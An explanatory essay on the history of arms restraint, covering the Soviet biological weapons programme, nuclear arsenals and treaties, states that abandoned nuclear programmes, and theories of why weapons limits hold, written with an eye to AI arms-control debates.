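In April 1979 a military plant in the city of Sverdlovsk accidentally released anthrax, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. They repeated this explanation when the United States demanded one in 1980, and in 1988 Soviet doctors travelled to America to present it in person.

Meselson was among the outside scientists who had found the meat story plausible. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he led a team to the city and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the plant. Establishing this took more than a decade because the convention gave nobody the right to inspect the site.

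Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described the programme to British and American officials. The two governments protested to Moscow the following spring. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, took a draft of the Soviet reply to the Foreign Ministry. By his account, a deputy minister told him that he knew who Alibek was and what he did, and that he knew nothing in the document was true.

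Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and diplomats raised the Soviet biological weapons programme with Mikhail Gorbachev and his foreign minister as many as fifteen times. Gorbachev denied having an offensive programme, but Leitenberg, drawing on Politburo documents, is certain that he knew about it. The Soviet military often lied to Gorbachev, and he was losing control of the country, so he may not have been able to close the programme even if he had tried. The American and British governments kept the dispute quiet, partly because they did not want to weaken him further.

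Boris Yeltsin took over in Moscow around the start of 1992 and, under American pressure, publicly admitted that the programme had existed. He also confirmed that the military had caused the deaths in Sverdlovsk, where he had been Communist Party chief at the time. In April he ordered the programme closed, but he left in place the officials who had run it, some of whom had advised him to continue. Alibek defected to the United States that autumn.

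In September 1992 Russia signed a statement with Britain and the United States that promised access to its military biological sites. Western experts visited civilian sites, and American and European money helped convert many of them. But Russian negotiators demanded matching access to American facilities and detailed rules before allowing visits to the military sites, and the talks had failed by 1996. Three military institutes remained closed to foreign visitors. Leitenberg concluded in 2014 that outsiders still did not know whether the programme had ever fully ended.

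### Why did Moscow go on?

One possibility is that Soviet leaders thought the Americans were cheating. The FBI and the US Army had been feeding them false information about American weapons research since the mid-1960s. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to suggest that the American programme was continuing in secret. The National Security Council and the CIA found out only in 1971, and the deception stopped by the middle of that year.

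Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas suggested in their 2012 history that the deception might have mattered. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes them as saying it may have led to a great expansion of anthrax production. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises their view more cautiously, saying the deception may have reinforced a belief the Soviets already held. By 2014 Leitenberg had concluded that the deception did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. Neither the Central Committee documents he had seen nor the officials he interviewed mentioned it. But the documents date from 1986 to 1992, so the lack of any mention in them is fairly weak evidence about a decision made in 1971. The records from 1971 are still secret.

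The ambition of Soviet scientists is a better-supported explanation. Stalin's government had suppressed genetics, and Soviet biology was far behind. In 1971 several leading scientists told the Central Committee that the new genetics could produce better weapons, and cited the foreign threat as part of their case. Zilinskas describes this as playing "the military card" to get money for their field. The Defence Ministry does not seem to have been especially keen.

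The treaty also made cheating attractive. If the United States had really stopped, the Soviet Union could gain a weapon its rival lacked, and no inspectors would catch it cheating. Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat who defected in 1978, recalled that the Soviet military saw no harm in signing a treaty that nobody would enforce.

The Soviet programme is hard to reconcile with the idea that an arms race needs two sides. In Richardson's equations, a state whose rival disarms will cut its own arms to the level it wanted for its own reasons, but the Soviet programme grew. By Huntington's definition, there was no longer an arms race in biological weapons after 1969, because only one side was arming.

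The Soviet programme shows that one side can stop without the other following, which is a discouraging precedent for anyone who hopes that a country could start a general slowdown by going first. It is not evidence that weapons would multiply in a world without enemies, because the Cold War was still going on and Soviet officials told some of their scientists that the Americans were doing the same work.

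When Pasechnik revealed what the Soviets had built, neither the United States nor Britain restarted its own offensive programme. They responded with protests, defensive research and, later, money to convert the laboratories, even though a rival had a large lead in a weapon of mass destruction. Rivalry therefore does not always force states to match each other's weapons.

### Two objections from the AI debate

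The LessWrong sceptic's point about contagious germs implies that states avoided only agents too dangerous to use, and gave up nothing they wanted.

Fear of infecting one's own side does not explain which biological weapons states gave up and which they kept. Nixon renounced all biological weapons, although most of the American arsenal consisted of agents that do not readily spread from person to person. Anthrax, the best-known example, hardly does so at all. The Soviet Union stockpiled smallpox, one of the most contagious diseases known, and kept it as a weapon even after vaccination had wiped out the natural disease. Fear of contagion may well have influenced which agents the Americans chose, but it cannot explain why they later gave up the ones that do not readily spread.

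The other objection came up in the online debate about overhangs, where one commenter claimed that if a great power today caught another breaking a vital arms treaty, it would quickly start a nuclear war. Someone replied that the Soviet Union had broken the Biological Weapons Convention and no nuclear war had followed. The first commenter answered that the Soviets had probably never broken it, because the Politburo needed only a piece of paper reclassifying the programme as defence.

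This misreads the treaty. The exemption covers only types and quantities of germs that have a peaceful justification, and a government cannot supply one by changing a label. The treaty also has no exemption for weapons designed to spread germs for hostile purposes, which the Soviet Union had. Russia admitted the violation in the 1992 statement, but Zilinskas notes that under Vladimir Putin senior officials went back to saying the programme had been purely defensive and lawful.

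The commenter did identify a weakness in the treaty, which does not ban research and has no court or inspectorate to decide where defence ends. In September 2001 the *New York Times* reported that the CIA had secretly built and tested a copy of a Soviet germ bomb, without live germs, to study the threat. American officials called this defensive, while some arms control lawyers thought it broke the ban on weapons. A modest offensive programme could be passed off as defensive in the same way, but the Soviet one was much too large for that, so Moscow had to lie about it.

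### The protocol that failed

The Politburo seems to have worried more about inspection than about the treaty banning biological weapons. In November 1986 it began to discuss destroying the biological stockpiles because it expected a future chemical weapons treaty to bring foreign inspectors onto Soviet sites. It meant to keep the rest of the programme, and the military delayed the destruction until about 1989. The threat of inspection under a different treaty therefore had some effect, but only on what inspectors might have seen.

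Members of the Biological Weapons Convention set up a group of experts in 1991 to study possible ways to verify compliance. From 1995 to 2001, diplomats negotiated a protocol that would have required declarations and allowed visits and investigations. In July 2001 the United States rejected the draft. Its ambassador, Donald Mahley, said that a cheat could still "conceal significant efforts in legitimately undeclared facilities", as Wasil and colleagues quote him. American officials also worried that inspectors would learn the secrets of drug companies and of defensive research. That December the United States tried to end the negotiating group's mandate, and the talks never resumed.

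The American objections that the protocol was too weak and too intrusive can both be true where vaccine makers and weapons makers use similar equipment. A short visit may expose a company's methods without proving that it isn't making weapons.

Iraq's case suggests that stronger inspection can expose a secret biological programme, though this took four years in a defeated country. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors had far wider powers there than the protocol would have given them. Iraq denied having had an offensive biological programme until July 1995, when the inspectors had gathered enough evidence to make the denial untenable. A senior defector then prompted it to admit that it had also filled weapons with biological agents.

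In 2022 the convention's members created a working group to strengthen it and put verification back on the agenda after 21 years. The group covers seven topics. Members also want it to recommend two new mechanisms, one to review scientific developments and one to promote cooperation between countries (CBW Events, 2026). The group made modest progress at its February 2026 session, according to CBW Events' *The closure of the Eighth Session and some reflections* (2026).

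By the end of August, delegates had agreed or nearly agreed on 93.5% of the text, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). They had five working days left, in December. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who had presided over the 2022 conference, told them that without an agreement "the whole process risks imploding". The next full review of the treaty is due in 2027.

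Even success in December would not start inspections, because the verification passages that delegates were working out in August concern which questions future talks should cover.

### How many states?

The best-documented programmes are those of Germany (for sabotage in the First World War), France, Japan, the Soviet Union, Britain, Canada, the United States, South Africa and Iraq. In a 2017 review, W. Seth Carus of the US National Defense University counted 23 states that have had programmes since 1915, including probable and possible cases. Most countries with a modern drug industry seem never to have tried to develop biological weapons.

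The number of present programmes is much less certain. In recent annual reports, the US State Department has assessed that Russia and North Korea have offensive programmes and has raised doubts about China and Iran. All four deny having such programmes. Britain told the OPCW in October 2026 that it was highly likely Russia had poisoned the opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a toxin in 2024, according to the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*. But a state can obtain enough poison for an assassination without a programme to make weapons for war.

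American intelligence badly underestimated the Soviet biological weapons programme before Pasechnik defected, and in 2003 it was confident that Iraq had mobile germ laboratories that did not exist. Two current programmes is a reasonable estimate, but given these past errors, the true number could be zero or several.

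## Nuclear weapons: built in tens of thousands, held by few states

Outsiders can count nuclear warheads fairly well. The United States had two atomic bombs at the end of 1945, 299 in 1950 and 18,638 in 1960. The world total peaked at about 70,300 in 1986, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a running estimate that Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) keep for the Federation of American Scientists. Kristensen estimates that the total had fallen to 22,600 by 2010 and to 12,187 by the start of 2026.

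The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) estimates that about a fifth of those 12,187 warheads are retired but not yet dismantled, and that armed forces could use the rest.

| Country | Usable, January 2025 | Usable, January 2026 | Retired, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 4,309 | 4,400 | 1,020 |
| United States | 3,700 | 3,700 | 1,342 |
| China | 600 | 620 | – |
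| France | 290 | 290 | 80 |
| Britain | 225 | 225 | – |
| India | 180 | 190 | – |
| Pakistan | 170 | 170 | – |
| Israel | 90 | 90 | – |
| North Korea | 50 | 60 | – |
| Total | 9,614 | 9,745 | 2,442 |

Russia accounts for 91 of the 131 warheads added in 2025. Kristensen and Korda (2026) explain in *World nuclear forces* that this increase partly reflects a reassessment based on new information, so the real growth that year was probably smaller. But Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026) finds that the number of usable warheads has risen every year since a low of 9,272 in 2017, by about 5% in total.

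China's arsenal is growing fastest. It may pass 1,000 warheads by 2030, which would still be about a quarter of the American or Russian stockpile, according to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026). India and North Korea are also adding warheads. Britain raised its warhead ceiling from 225 to 260 in 2021, and President Macron ordered an increase in the French arsenal in March 2026.

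### Why the arsenals grew

Rivalry explains why the United States and the Soviet Union both built nuclear weapons, but not why they built so many. The two stockpiles did not rise together, as they would have if each country had simply matched the other's warheads in the way Richardson's equations describe. In 1960 the United States had more than ten times as many warheads as the Soviet Union and was still building quickly. The American stockpile peaked at 31,255 in 1967 and then shrank, while the Soviet one overtook it in the late 1970s and reached roughly 40,000 in 1986.

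The way military planners chose targets partly explains why so many weapons were built. The first joint American war plan, finished in December 1960, assigned more than 3,000 weapons to about 1,060 aiming points in the Soviet Union, China and their allies. The planners wanted to be nearly certain of destroying each target, so they often assigned several weapons to it. By one calculation at the time, they would have used 300 to 500 kilotons to do the damage that 13 kilotons had done at Hiroshima. As reconnaissance found more airfields and missile sites, the target list grew, and so did the demand for weapons.

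Both governments also feared a first strike that would destroy their weapons before they could use them. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* recounts that the United States initially tried to lock in a lead in numbers. As that lead narrowed, each side wanted enough weapons to absorb an attack and still retaliate.

Missiles with several warheads, each able to hit a different target, made this fear worse. Suppose two countries have 1,000 missiles each, and an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one silo. With one warhead per missile, an attacker who fires everything can destroy only half of the other side's missiles. With ten warheads per missile, it can aim two at every silo using 200 missiles and keep 800. The defender's natural response is to build more missiles, hide them in submarines or prepare to launch on warning.

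The American armed services were also competing with each other. In 1957 the army said it needed 151,000 nuclear weapons, including 106,000 for the battlefield. The navy argued that 45 missile submarines would be enough to deter the Soviet Union, which would have made many of the air force's bombers unnecessary. In Richardson's terms, some of this growth came from a state's own reasons for arming, although the services could hardly have justified their requests to Congress without a Soviet threat.

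### Why they shrank

Kristensen and colleagues point out that most of the fall in warhead numbers since 1986 happened in the 1990s. The timing suggests that the end of the Cold War mattered more than the arms control treaties that American officials often credit. The American stockpile fell from about 21,400 warheads in 1990 to 13,700 in 1992, but START I, the first treaty to cut long-range weapons, did not take effect until December 1994.

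Much of the early reduction in nuclear stockpiles came from unverified promises. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw nearly all its short-range nuclear weapons from foreign bases and surface ships. Gorbachev made similar promises eight days later. Both worried about who would control Soviet warheads if the Soviet Union broke up, and neither still had much need for nuclear artillery in Germany.

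The reductions are also easier to reverse than the totals suggest. Kristensen and colleagues estimate that the United States still stores about 20,000 plutonium cores from dismantled warheads.

### What the treaties limited

The main treaties between Washington and Moscow limited different parts of the nuclear competition.

| Treaty | In force | Limit | Main means of checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban | 1963– | No tests in the air, in space or under water | Each side's own sensors |
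| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) | 1972–2002 | Two missile-defence sites each, later one | Satellites |
| SALT I interim agreement | 1972–1977 | Launchers for long-range missiles | Satellites |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) | 1988–2019 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Inspections, satellites |
| START I | 1994–2009 | 6,000 warheads and 1,600 missiles and bombers each | Inspections, satellites |
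| New START | 2011–2026 | 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers each | Inspections, satellites |

Two of the early treaties led the superpowers to substitute what was still allowed for what was restricted. The test ban moved explosions underground, where the superpowers carried out hundreds more. This spared people much fallout but did not stop weapons development. SALT I froze the number of missile launchers but not the warheads on each missile, and both sides' long-range warheads more than doubled during the 1970s.

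The ABM Treaty instead dealt with a cause of the growth in arsenals. If one country can shoot down 100 missiles, its rival has a reason to build 100 more. Both governments removed that reason by giving up most of their defences. The United States left the treaty in 2002 because it wanted protection against smaller powers such as North Korea. It is now planning a much larger system, Golden Dome, which SIPRI reports could cost $1.2 trillion.

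Satellite images show how many silos, submarines and bombers a country has, but not how many warheads are inside each missile. Under the later treaties, each country declared its weapons and let the other's inspectors check a sample of them. For the INF Treaty, inspectors had to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. They did this without opening the missiles, by measuring the neutrons coming from the warheads, which differed between the two.

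*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how well nuclear verification systems have worked. It finds no known major failure in the strongest system of each kind, whether for limiting superpower arsenals, stopping new states from getting the bomb, or detecting tests. The systems caught the few known attempts at serious cheating. This record is impressive, although it would not include a violation that nobody ever detected. Baker also notes that every strong system grew out of a weaker one, sometimes after an embarrassing failure.

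The later Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 prohibits all nuclear test explosions. It has never come into force because several states, including the United States and China, have not ratified it. Its roughly 300 monitoring stations operate anyway, using sensors to detect explosions and sampling the air for radioactive particles. North Korea conducted every confirmed nuclear test between 1999 and 2025, so states have largely kept to the ban even though the treaty is not in force.

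### After New START

New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, was weakening well before it expired in February 2026. The treaty allowed each side up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026), but the pandemic halted them in 2020. They never resumed, and in 2023 the two governments stopped exchanging data.

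The Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Weapons* reports that the United States declared 1,419 deployed warheads on 662 missiles and bombers in March 2023. Kristensen and colleagues now count about 1,670, but they include the weapons stored at bomber bases, while the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead. The higher count therefore does not mean that the United States broke the treaty's limit.

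The Russian newspaper Kommersant reported in August that Moscow had offered to keep the main limits for a while after the treaty expired, but that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. China has refused to join such talks, arguing that its arsenal is much smaller. It also has a military reason for secrecy. China promises not to use nuclear weapons first, so its forces must survive an attack, and Portal Obronny's *Kontrola zbrojeń po New START* explains that revealing their locations would help an attacker target them.

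Trump, Xi and Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026 and agreed to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks. They set no timetable and announced no arms control talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* quotes Trump as saying afterwards, "Once you have the nuclear weapons, it's very hard to not have them." The United States and Russia still carry out several Cold War measures against accidental war, such as warning each other before missile tests.

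Lewis (2026), in *The 700 Club*, suggests that all three countries pledge to stay under New START's old limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers. The proposal is attractive because none of them would have to cut anything and satellites could do the counting. But it would limit only weapons that nobody was about to build, a kind of agreement Huntington would have recognised, and it would not stop anyone from putting more warheads on existing missiles. Lewis accepts this and defends the pledge mainly as a way to gain time for talks.

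The two largest arsenals are therefore under no binding limit for the first time in decades, apart from a gap of about a year before New START took effect. No sudden build-up has followed so far. SIPRI expects the United States and Russia to deploy more warheads in the coming years, and they could do much of this by loading spare warheads onto missiles they already have.

### Fewer nuclear states than Kennedy feared

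In March 1963 four countries had nuclear weapons: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. President Kennedy told reporters that ten countries might have them by 1970, and 15, 20 or 25 during the 1970s. China tested a bomb in 1964, Israel probably had one by 1967, and India, Pakistan and North Korea followed. South Africa built nuclear weapons and later gave them up. More than sixty years after Kennedy's warning, nine countries have them.

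Kennedy was arguing for a test ban when he said this would happen "unless we are successful". Governments then spent decades trying to prevent it, so the low number doesn't show that his fear was foolish.

Many more states looked into building a bomb than ever had one. Scholars count from about 20 to nearly 30 states that explored the idea or began a programme and then stopped, depending on how much work a state must have done to be included. These states include Switzerland, Australia, South Korea, Taiwan, Brazil, Argentina and Libya. Separately, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan inherited Soviet weapons in 1991 and had sent them all to Russia by the end of 1996.

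### Sweden stops before building one

Sweden had better reasons than most countries to build nuclear weapons. It was neutral, no ally had pledged to defend it, and the Soviet Union lay across the Baltic. It also had uranium, good engineers and a large aircraft industry. Military researchers began studying nuclear weapons in 1945. In 1954 the supreme commander, Nils Swedlund, publicly called for them, and the armed forces eventually wanted about 100 small warheads to use against an invasion fleet and the ports it sailed from.

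The governing Social Democrats were split, and the party's women's federation led the opposition. In 1958 Prime Minister Tage Erlander settled on a compromise. The government would not allow research aimed at building a bomb, but it would fund research on protection against one. Studying protection requires learning how bombs work, so much of the research useful for building one continued. Sweden also planned reactors that could produce plutonium as well as electricity.

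This delayed the decision, and over the next few years the case for a bomb weakened. Public support fell from about 40% in 1957 to under 20% in 1965. The air force realised that a bomb would compete with new aircraft for money. The United States refused to help with weapons but sold reactor technology and fuel cheaply for peaceful use, which made a domestic plutonium supply look expensive. Many Swedish officers also expected that the Americans would not let the Soviet Union take Sweden, regardless of treaty commitments. Sweden signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 and ended its remaining weapons research by 1972.

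Sweden is strong evidence against the claim that rivalry forces a weapon into use. It did not build nuclear weapons, even though a threatening neighbour had them, its commanders thought they would be useful, and it could probably have built its own within several years.

### South Africa builds six and destroys them

South Africa went much further. Its white minority government approved work on a nuclear explosive in 1974, as Portugal's African empire collapsed and hostile governments came to power nearby. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted a test site in the Kalahari Desert, and American and Soviet pressure made South Africa abandon a planned test. It finished its first device in 1979 and eventually had six bombs and parts of a seventh, all simple uranium weapons similar to the Hiroshima bomb.

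The government meant to use the bombs to blackmail friendly Western governments, and had no real plan to fire them. If Soviet-backed forces threatened the country, it would privately reveal the bombs to those governments, and test one if necessary, so that they would step in to prevent a nuclear war.

By the time F. W. de Klerk became president in September 1989, Cuba had agreed to withdraw its large army from Angola, and the Soviet Union was losing interest in Africa. De Klerk also wanted to end South Africa's isolation. He ordered the nuclear weapons programme closed, and engineers took the bombs apart and melted down the uranium. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991, and de Klerk told parliament about the bombs in March 1993. Inspectors compared the remaining uranium with the plant's production records and concluded that South Africa had declared everything.

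Some historians suspect that the government did not want to leave nuclear weapons to Nelson Mandela's party, which was likely to win power. De Klerk denied it, and historians cannot settle the question from the documents because he had most of them destroyed.

South Africa shows that a state can give up a finished weapon without having a better one to replace it, though South Africa did keep the uranium. The case shows less about rivalry, because South Africa had no nuclear-armed neighbour and the threat that had led it to build the bombs was disappearing.

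### What made states stop?

The Non-Proliferation Treaty recorded both decisions rather than causing them. It probably matters more to a state's neighbours. Under the treaty, states without the bomb promise not to acquire one and let inspectors check their nuclear plants, so a government that would build a bomb only if its neighbour did can wait. Baker counts only ten states outside that promise: the five the treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons, and five that are not members.

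Inspectors used to concentrate on the plants that a state declared, and they repeatedly missed secret ones. Iraq came close to building a bomb using secret plants before the Gulf War of 1991, and governments then gave inspectors broader powers to look for undeclared sites. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

For countries that have them, alliances seem to do more than the treaty to prevent them from building nuclear weapons. Japan and West Germany could both have built bombs, but they relied on American protection. South Korea began a secret programme in the early 1970s after the United States withdrew about 20,000 troops. Washington then threatened to end the security relationship, and Seoul gave up its plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium. A guarantee restrains an ally partly because the protector can threaten to withdraw it, so it is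 hard to separate reassurance from coercion. Guarantees do not always work, since Britain and France built their own bombs while allied with the United States.

Cost alone rarely decides whether a state builds nuclear weapons. South Africa spent less than a billion rand on its program over more than a decade, and Pakistan and North Korea built bombs while they were poor. Cost mattered in Sweden because the bomb would have displaced aircraft that the air force wanted more.

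Force has a mixed record of stopping nuclear programmes. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger, secret programme, which ended only after defeat in war and years of inspections. Libya gave up its equipment in 2003 after long sanctions and the interception of a ship carrying centrifuge parts. Eight years later NATO helped rebels overthrow Muammar Gaddafi. Russia promised in 1994 to respect Ukraine's borders when Ukraine gave up its inherited warheads, but invaded in 2014 and again in 2022. Any government deciding whether to give up its nuclear weapons or programme now has the cases of Libya and Ukraine to consider.

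For most states that stopped, the best explanation is that countries that kept their own nuclear weapons both protected and pressured them. This is good evidence that restraint can spread widely, but weaker evidence that the leading powers will restrain themselves, because no country could protect or pressure the United States in the same way.

### Nuclear weapons that nobody fielded

Even the nuclear powers abandoned some of their ideas. From 1946 the US Air Force tried to build a bomber powered by a nuclear reactor, which could have stayed in the air for days. The shielding needed to protect the crew from the reactor made the aircraft too heavy to perform well, and a crash would have scattered radioactive material. In December 1958 *Aviation Week* wrongly reported that the Soviets were already flying such a bomber, which helped keep the project going. President Kennedy cancelled it in March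 1961, after 15 years and about $1 billion, because it was a bad weapon rather than out of restraint. He said that a militarily useful aircraft was "still very remote". By then bombers could refuel in the air, and missiles could reach the Soviet Union in half an hour.

Project Pluto came closer to working. It was a ramjet, an engine that takes in air at high speed, heats it and blows it out of the back. Pluto heated the air with a reactor instead of burning fuel. The engine was meant to power an unmanned missile that would fly just above the ground at three times the speed of sound and drop hydrogen bombs along its route. A test engine ran at full power for about five minutes in May 1964, and the Pentagon cancelled the project that July. Ballistic missiles were faster, and nobody had found a safe place to test a flying reactor with no shielding. Some officials also thought the missile too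 provocative and feared that the Soviets would copy it. That concern counts as restraint, but the project would probably have been cancelled without it.

Russia has since revived the idea. In October 2025 it tested the Burevestnik, a nuclear-powered cruise missile, over a claimed 14,000 kilometres. Kristensen and Korda note that several earlier tests failed catastrophically and think the missile is probably years from service. Putin has presented it as an answer to American missile defences, which the ABM Treaty used to limit. Such a weapon made little sense in 1964, but it can look more attractive when the alternatives become less reliable.

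The physicist Edward Teller made the most extreme proposal in 1954, when he told government advisers that his laboratory was considering a bomb of 10,000 megatons. That is around five times the combined yield of all the warheads available for use today, which Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor puts at the equivalent of more than 135,000 Hiroshima bombs. The physicist Isidor Rabi dismissed the idea as an advertising stunt, and nobody built the bomb.

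The 10,000-megaton bomb appalled some advisers, and it was also inefficient. The area a blast destroys grows roughly with the two-thirds power of its yield, so one 10,000-megaton bomb destroys about 460 times the area of a one-megaton bomb, while 10,000 separate one-megaton bombs destroy 10,000 times the area. The smaller bombs would also fit on missiles, and a commander could choose where to send each one.

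These three count against a strict reading of Huntington's remark that whatever is technically possible tends to become politically necessary. In an intense race, with plenty of money, American officials still asked whether a weapon was better than the ones they had. None of the three is a good example of states giving up something they wanted.

### Could a bomb ignite the air?

At a meeting in Berkeley in the summer of 1942, Teller raised the possibility that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The bomb would briefly be hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air, which would release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to cause more fusion, the reaction would spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer took the worry seriously enough to travel to Michigan to discuss it with Arthur Compton, who oversaw the research.

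Hans Bethe soon calculated that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere, because the hot air would lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could supply it. Teller and two colleagues set out the argument in a 1946 report, a year after the first explosions. They found that energy losses exceeded gains at every temperature they considered, even under pessimistic assumptions, though they also recommended further work.

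The LessWrong commenter's claim that the physicists set a limit on the acceptable risk comes from a 1959 magazine article. In it, the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton had told her he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. No known wartime document contains this figure. Bethe rejected the story. He had calculated that the reaction could not sustain itself, and his calculation did not produce a probability.

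In his 1956 memoir, however, Compton wrote that the bomb must never be made unless the scientists could firmly rule out igniting the air or the sea. He may well have meant it, and if so he deserves credit for being willing to stop, but the numerical threshold was probably invented later. It is also unclear whether he could have stopped the project, since the army and the president controlled it.

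American scientists miscalculated the yield of Castle Bravo, a hydrogen bomb test in 1954. They expected about 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had overlooked a reaction in one form of lithium. The fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

### Eighty-one years without use

No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Fear of retaliation is an obvious explanation for why the United States and the Soviet Union did not use them against each other, as it was for gas in Europe, but it explains less about wars against countries without the bomb. The United States did not use nuclear weapons in Korea or Vietnam, though commanders sometimes wanted the option. In February 1968 General William Westmoreland began planning to move nuclear weapons to South Vietnam, but President Johnson found out and ordered him to stop.

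The political scientist Nina Tannenwald argues that a taboo had developed and leaders came to regard using the bomb as unthinkable. Others emphasise practical reasons. There were few good targets in the Vietnamese jungle, China or the Soviet Union might have entered the war, and using the bomb might have encouraged other states to build one. Whatever the reason, other governments seem to have counted on restraint. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel in 1973, and Argentina seized the Falkland Islands from Britain in 1982, although Israel and Britain could have used nuclear weapons with little risk of nuclear retaliation from their attackers.

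Luck also played some part. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, American ships dropped small depth charges to force a Soviet submarine to the surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. By some accounts its captain wanted to fire, and another officer, Vasily Arkhipov, talked him out of it.

The risk of nuclear use can be worrying even after a long period without it. If the chance of use had been 1% every year, there would still have been about a 44% chance of 81 years without it. In May 2025 India struck Pakistani air and missile bases that probably have nuclear roles. Kristensen and Korda report that both sides deliberately kept the fighting conventional.

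## What separates weapons that were restrained from those that were not

When Britain and Germany went to war in September 1939, both had promised not to sink merchant ships without warning, bomb civilians or use poison gas. Jeffrey Legro's *Cooperation under Fire* recounts how the limits on submarines broke down almost at once and those on bombing within about a year, while the ban on gas lasted. The governments and the stakes were the same in all three cases, so the difference must lie in the weapons, the rules or the armed forces.

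### Useful, horrible and easy to define

*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022) argues that a limit on a weapon works when it is both desirable and feasible. States want a limit when the weapon seems more horrible than useful, and usefulness matters most. A limit is feasible when the line is clear, states can comply with it and check whether others do, and few states have to agree. States then keep to the limit because they fear retaliation in kind. Whether the agreement is legally binding seems to make almost no difference.

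Their table covers 44 attempts to limit weapons, from ancient Indian rules about poisoned arrows to the cluster munitions treaty of 2008. Of the 41 with known outcomes, they rate 24 as successful or generally successful, six as failures, six as lasting for a time before ending, and five as having mixed or partial results. The outcomes of the three ancient attempts are unknown.

That figure somewhat overstates the success of arms control. Five of the successes are bans on weapons in Antarctica, weapons on the moon, weapons of mass destruction in orbit, nuclear weapons on the seabed, and weapons that leave undetectable fragments in the body. Few governments had much use for any of these. Excluding them leaves 19 successes out of 36. The ratings are also generous, since the Biological Weapons Convention counts as generally successful despite the enormous Soviet programme.

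The table is more informative about which kinds of rule fail. Three rows cover rules that let states keep a weapon but limited how they used it. These rules applied to submarines, landmines and incendiary weapons, and none was a clear success.

The rules for submarine warfare broke down in the Second World War because submarines could not easily follow them safely. The old law of the sea required a warship to stop a merchant ship, search it and see the crew to safety before sinking it. A submarine had no room for prisoners, and on the surface a merchant ship could ram it or sink it with a single gun. Governments nevertheless reaffirmed the rule in 1930 and 1936. On the day Britain declared war, Hitler ordered his submarines to obey it. Britain armed its merchant ships, which also radioed submarines' positions to British warships, and within weeks Germany was allowing attacks without warning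 on several classes of ship. The United States ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of Pearl Harbor.

Anyone can tell whether an army has kept a rule of "no gas". If a rule allows submarines to sink only some ships in some circumstances, each captain must decide, often in danger, whether an attack is allowed, and his enemy must guess what he intended. The theory therefore predicts that total bans will outlast partial ones in wartime. Complicated rules can still work in peacetime between a few parties, as the naval and nuclear treaties did.

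Because this account has many factors and no fixed weights, it can be made to fit almost any outcome after the fact. It is more useful when it is used to predict which change would break a limit, as it was for landmines.

### What inspectors might see

States that arm because they distrust each other could save money by opening their bases to inspectors instead, but they hardly ever do. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that inspections thorough enough to reassure one side may reveal so much that they endanger the other.

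Suppose one state might secretly build a weapon, and another state wants to prevent it. A deal saves both the cost of an arms race or a war, and the worried state can use that saving to reward the other for complying. Leaving out the model's discount for delay, the first state will keep the deal if

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

Here λ is the chance that a year of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance of detecting work that has not yet succeeded. S is the saving, which the cheat forfeits if caught. G is the weapon's value to the cheat, and k is the cost of a year's work.

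If S = 10, λ = 0.2, G = 30 and k = 1, the right-hand side is 5, so the worried state needs at least a 37.5% chance of detecting the work. If its satellites and spies can provide that, the two states can make a deal without inspectors. Otherwise, a deal requires the first state to let in inspectors, who will also notice weak air defences and the locations of other weapons. If any inspection with more than a 60% chance of detection would reveal enough to tempt the worried state to attack, a deal is possible when the chance is between 37.5% and 60%.

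If the weapon is more valuable, with G = 45, the worried state needs a 75% chance of detection. That is above the ceiling, so no deal is possible, even though both states would be better off with one. Without the ceiling, some level of inspection would always make a deal possible, however valuable the weapon was.

The theory fits what governments did between the world wars. They limited battleships, which spies could count. Britain resisted inspection of its other forces because inspectors might discover how weak those forces were, and France would not accept limits on Germany without inspection. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it thought the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections never reassured the United States, which invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman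 calculate that the rivalries they studied, including the Cold War, account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

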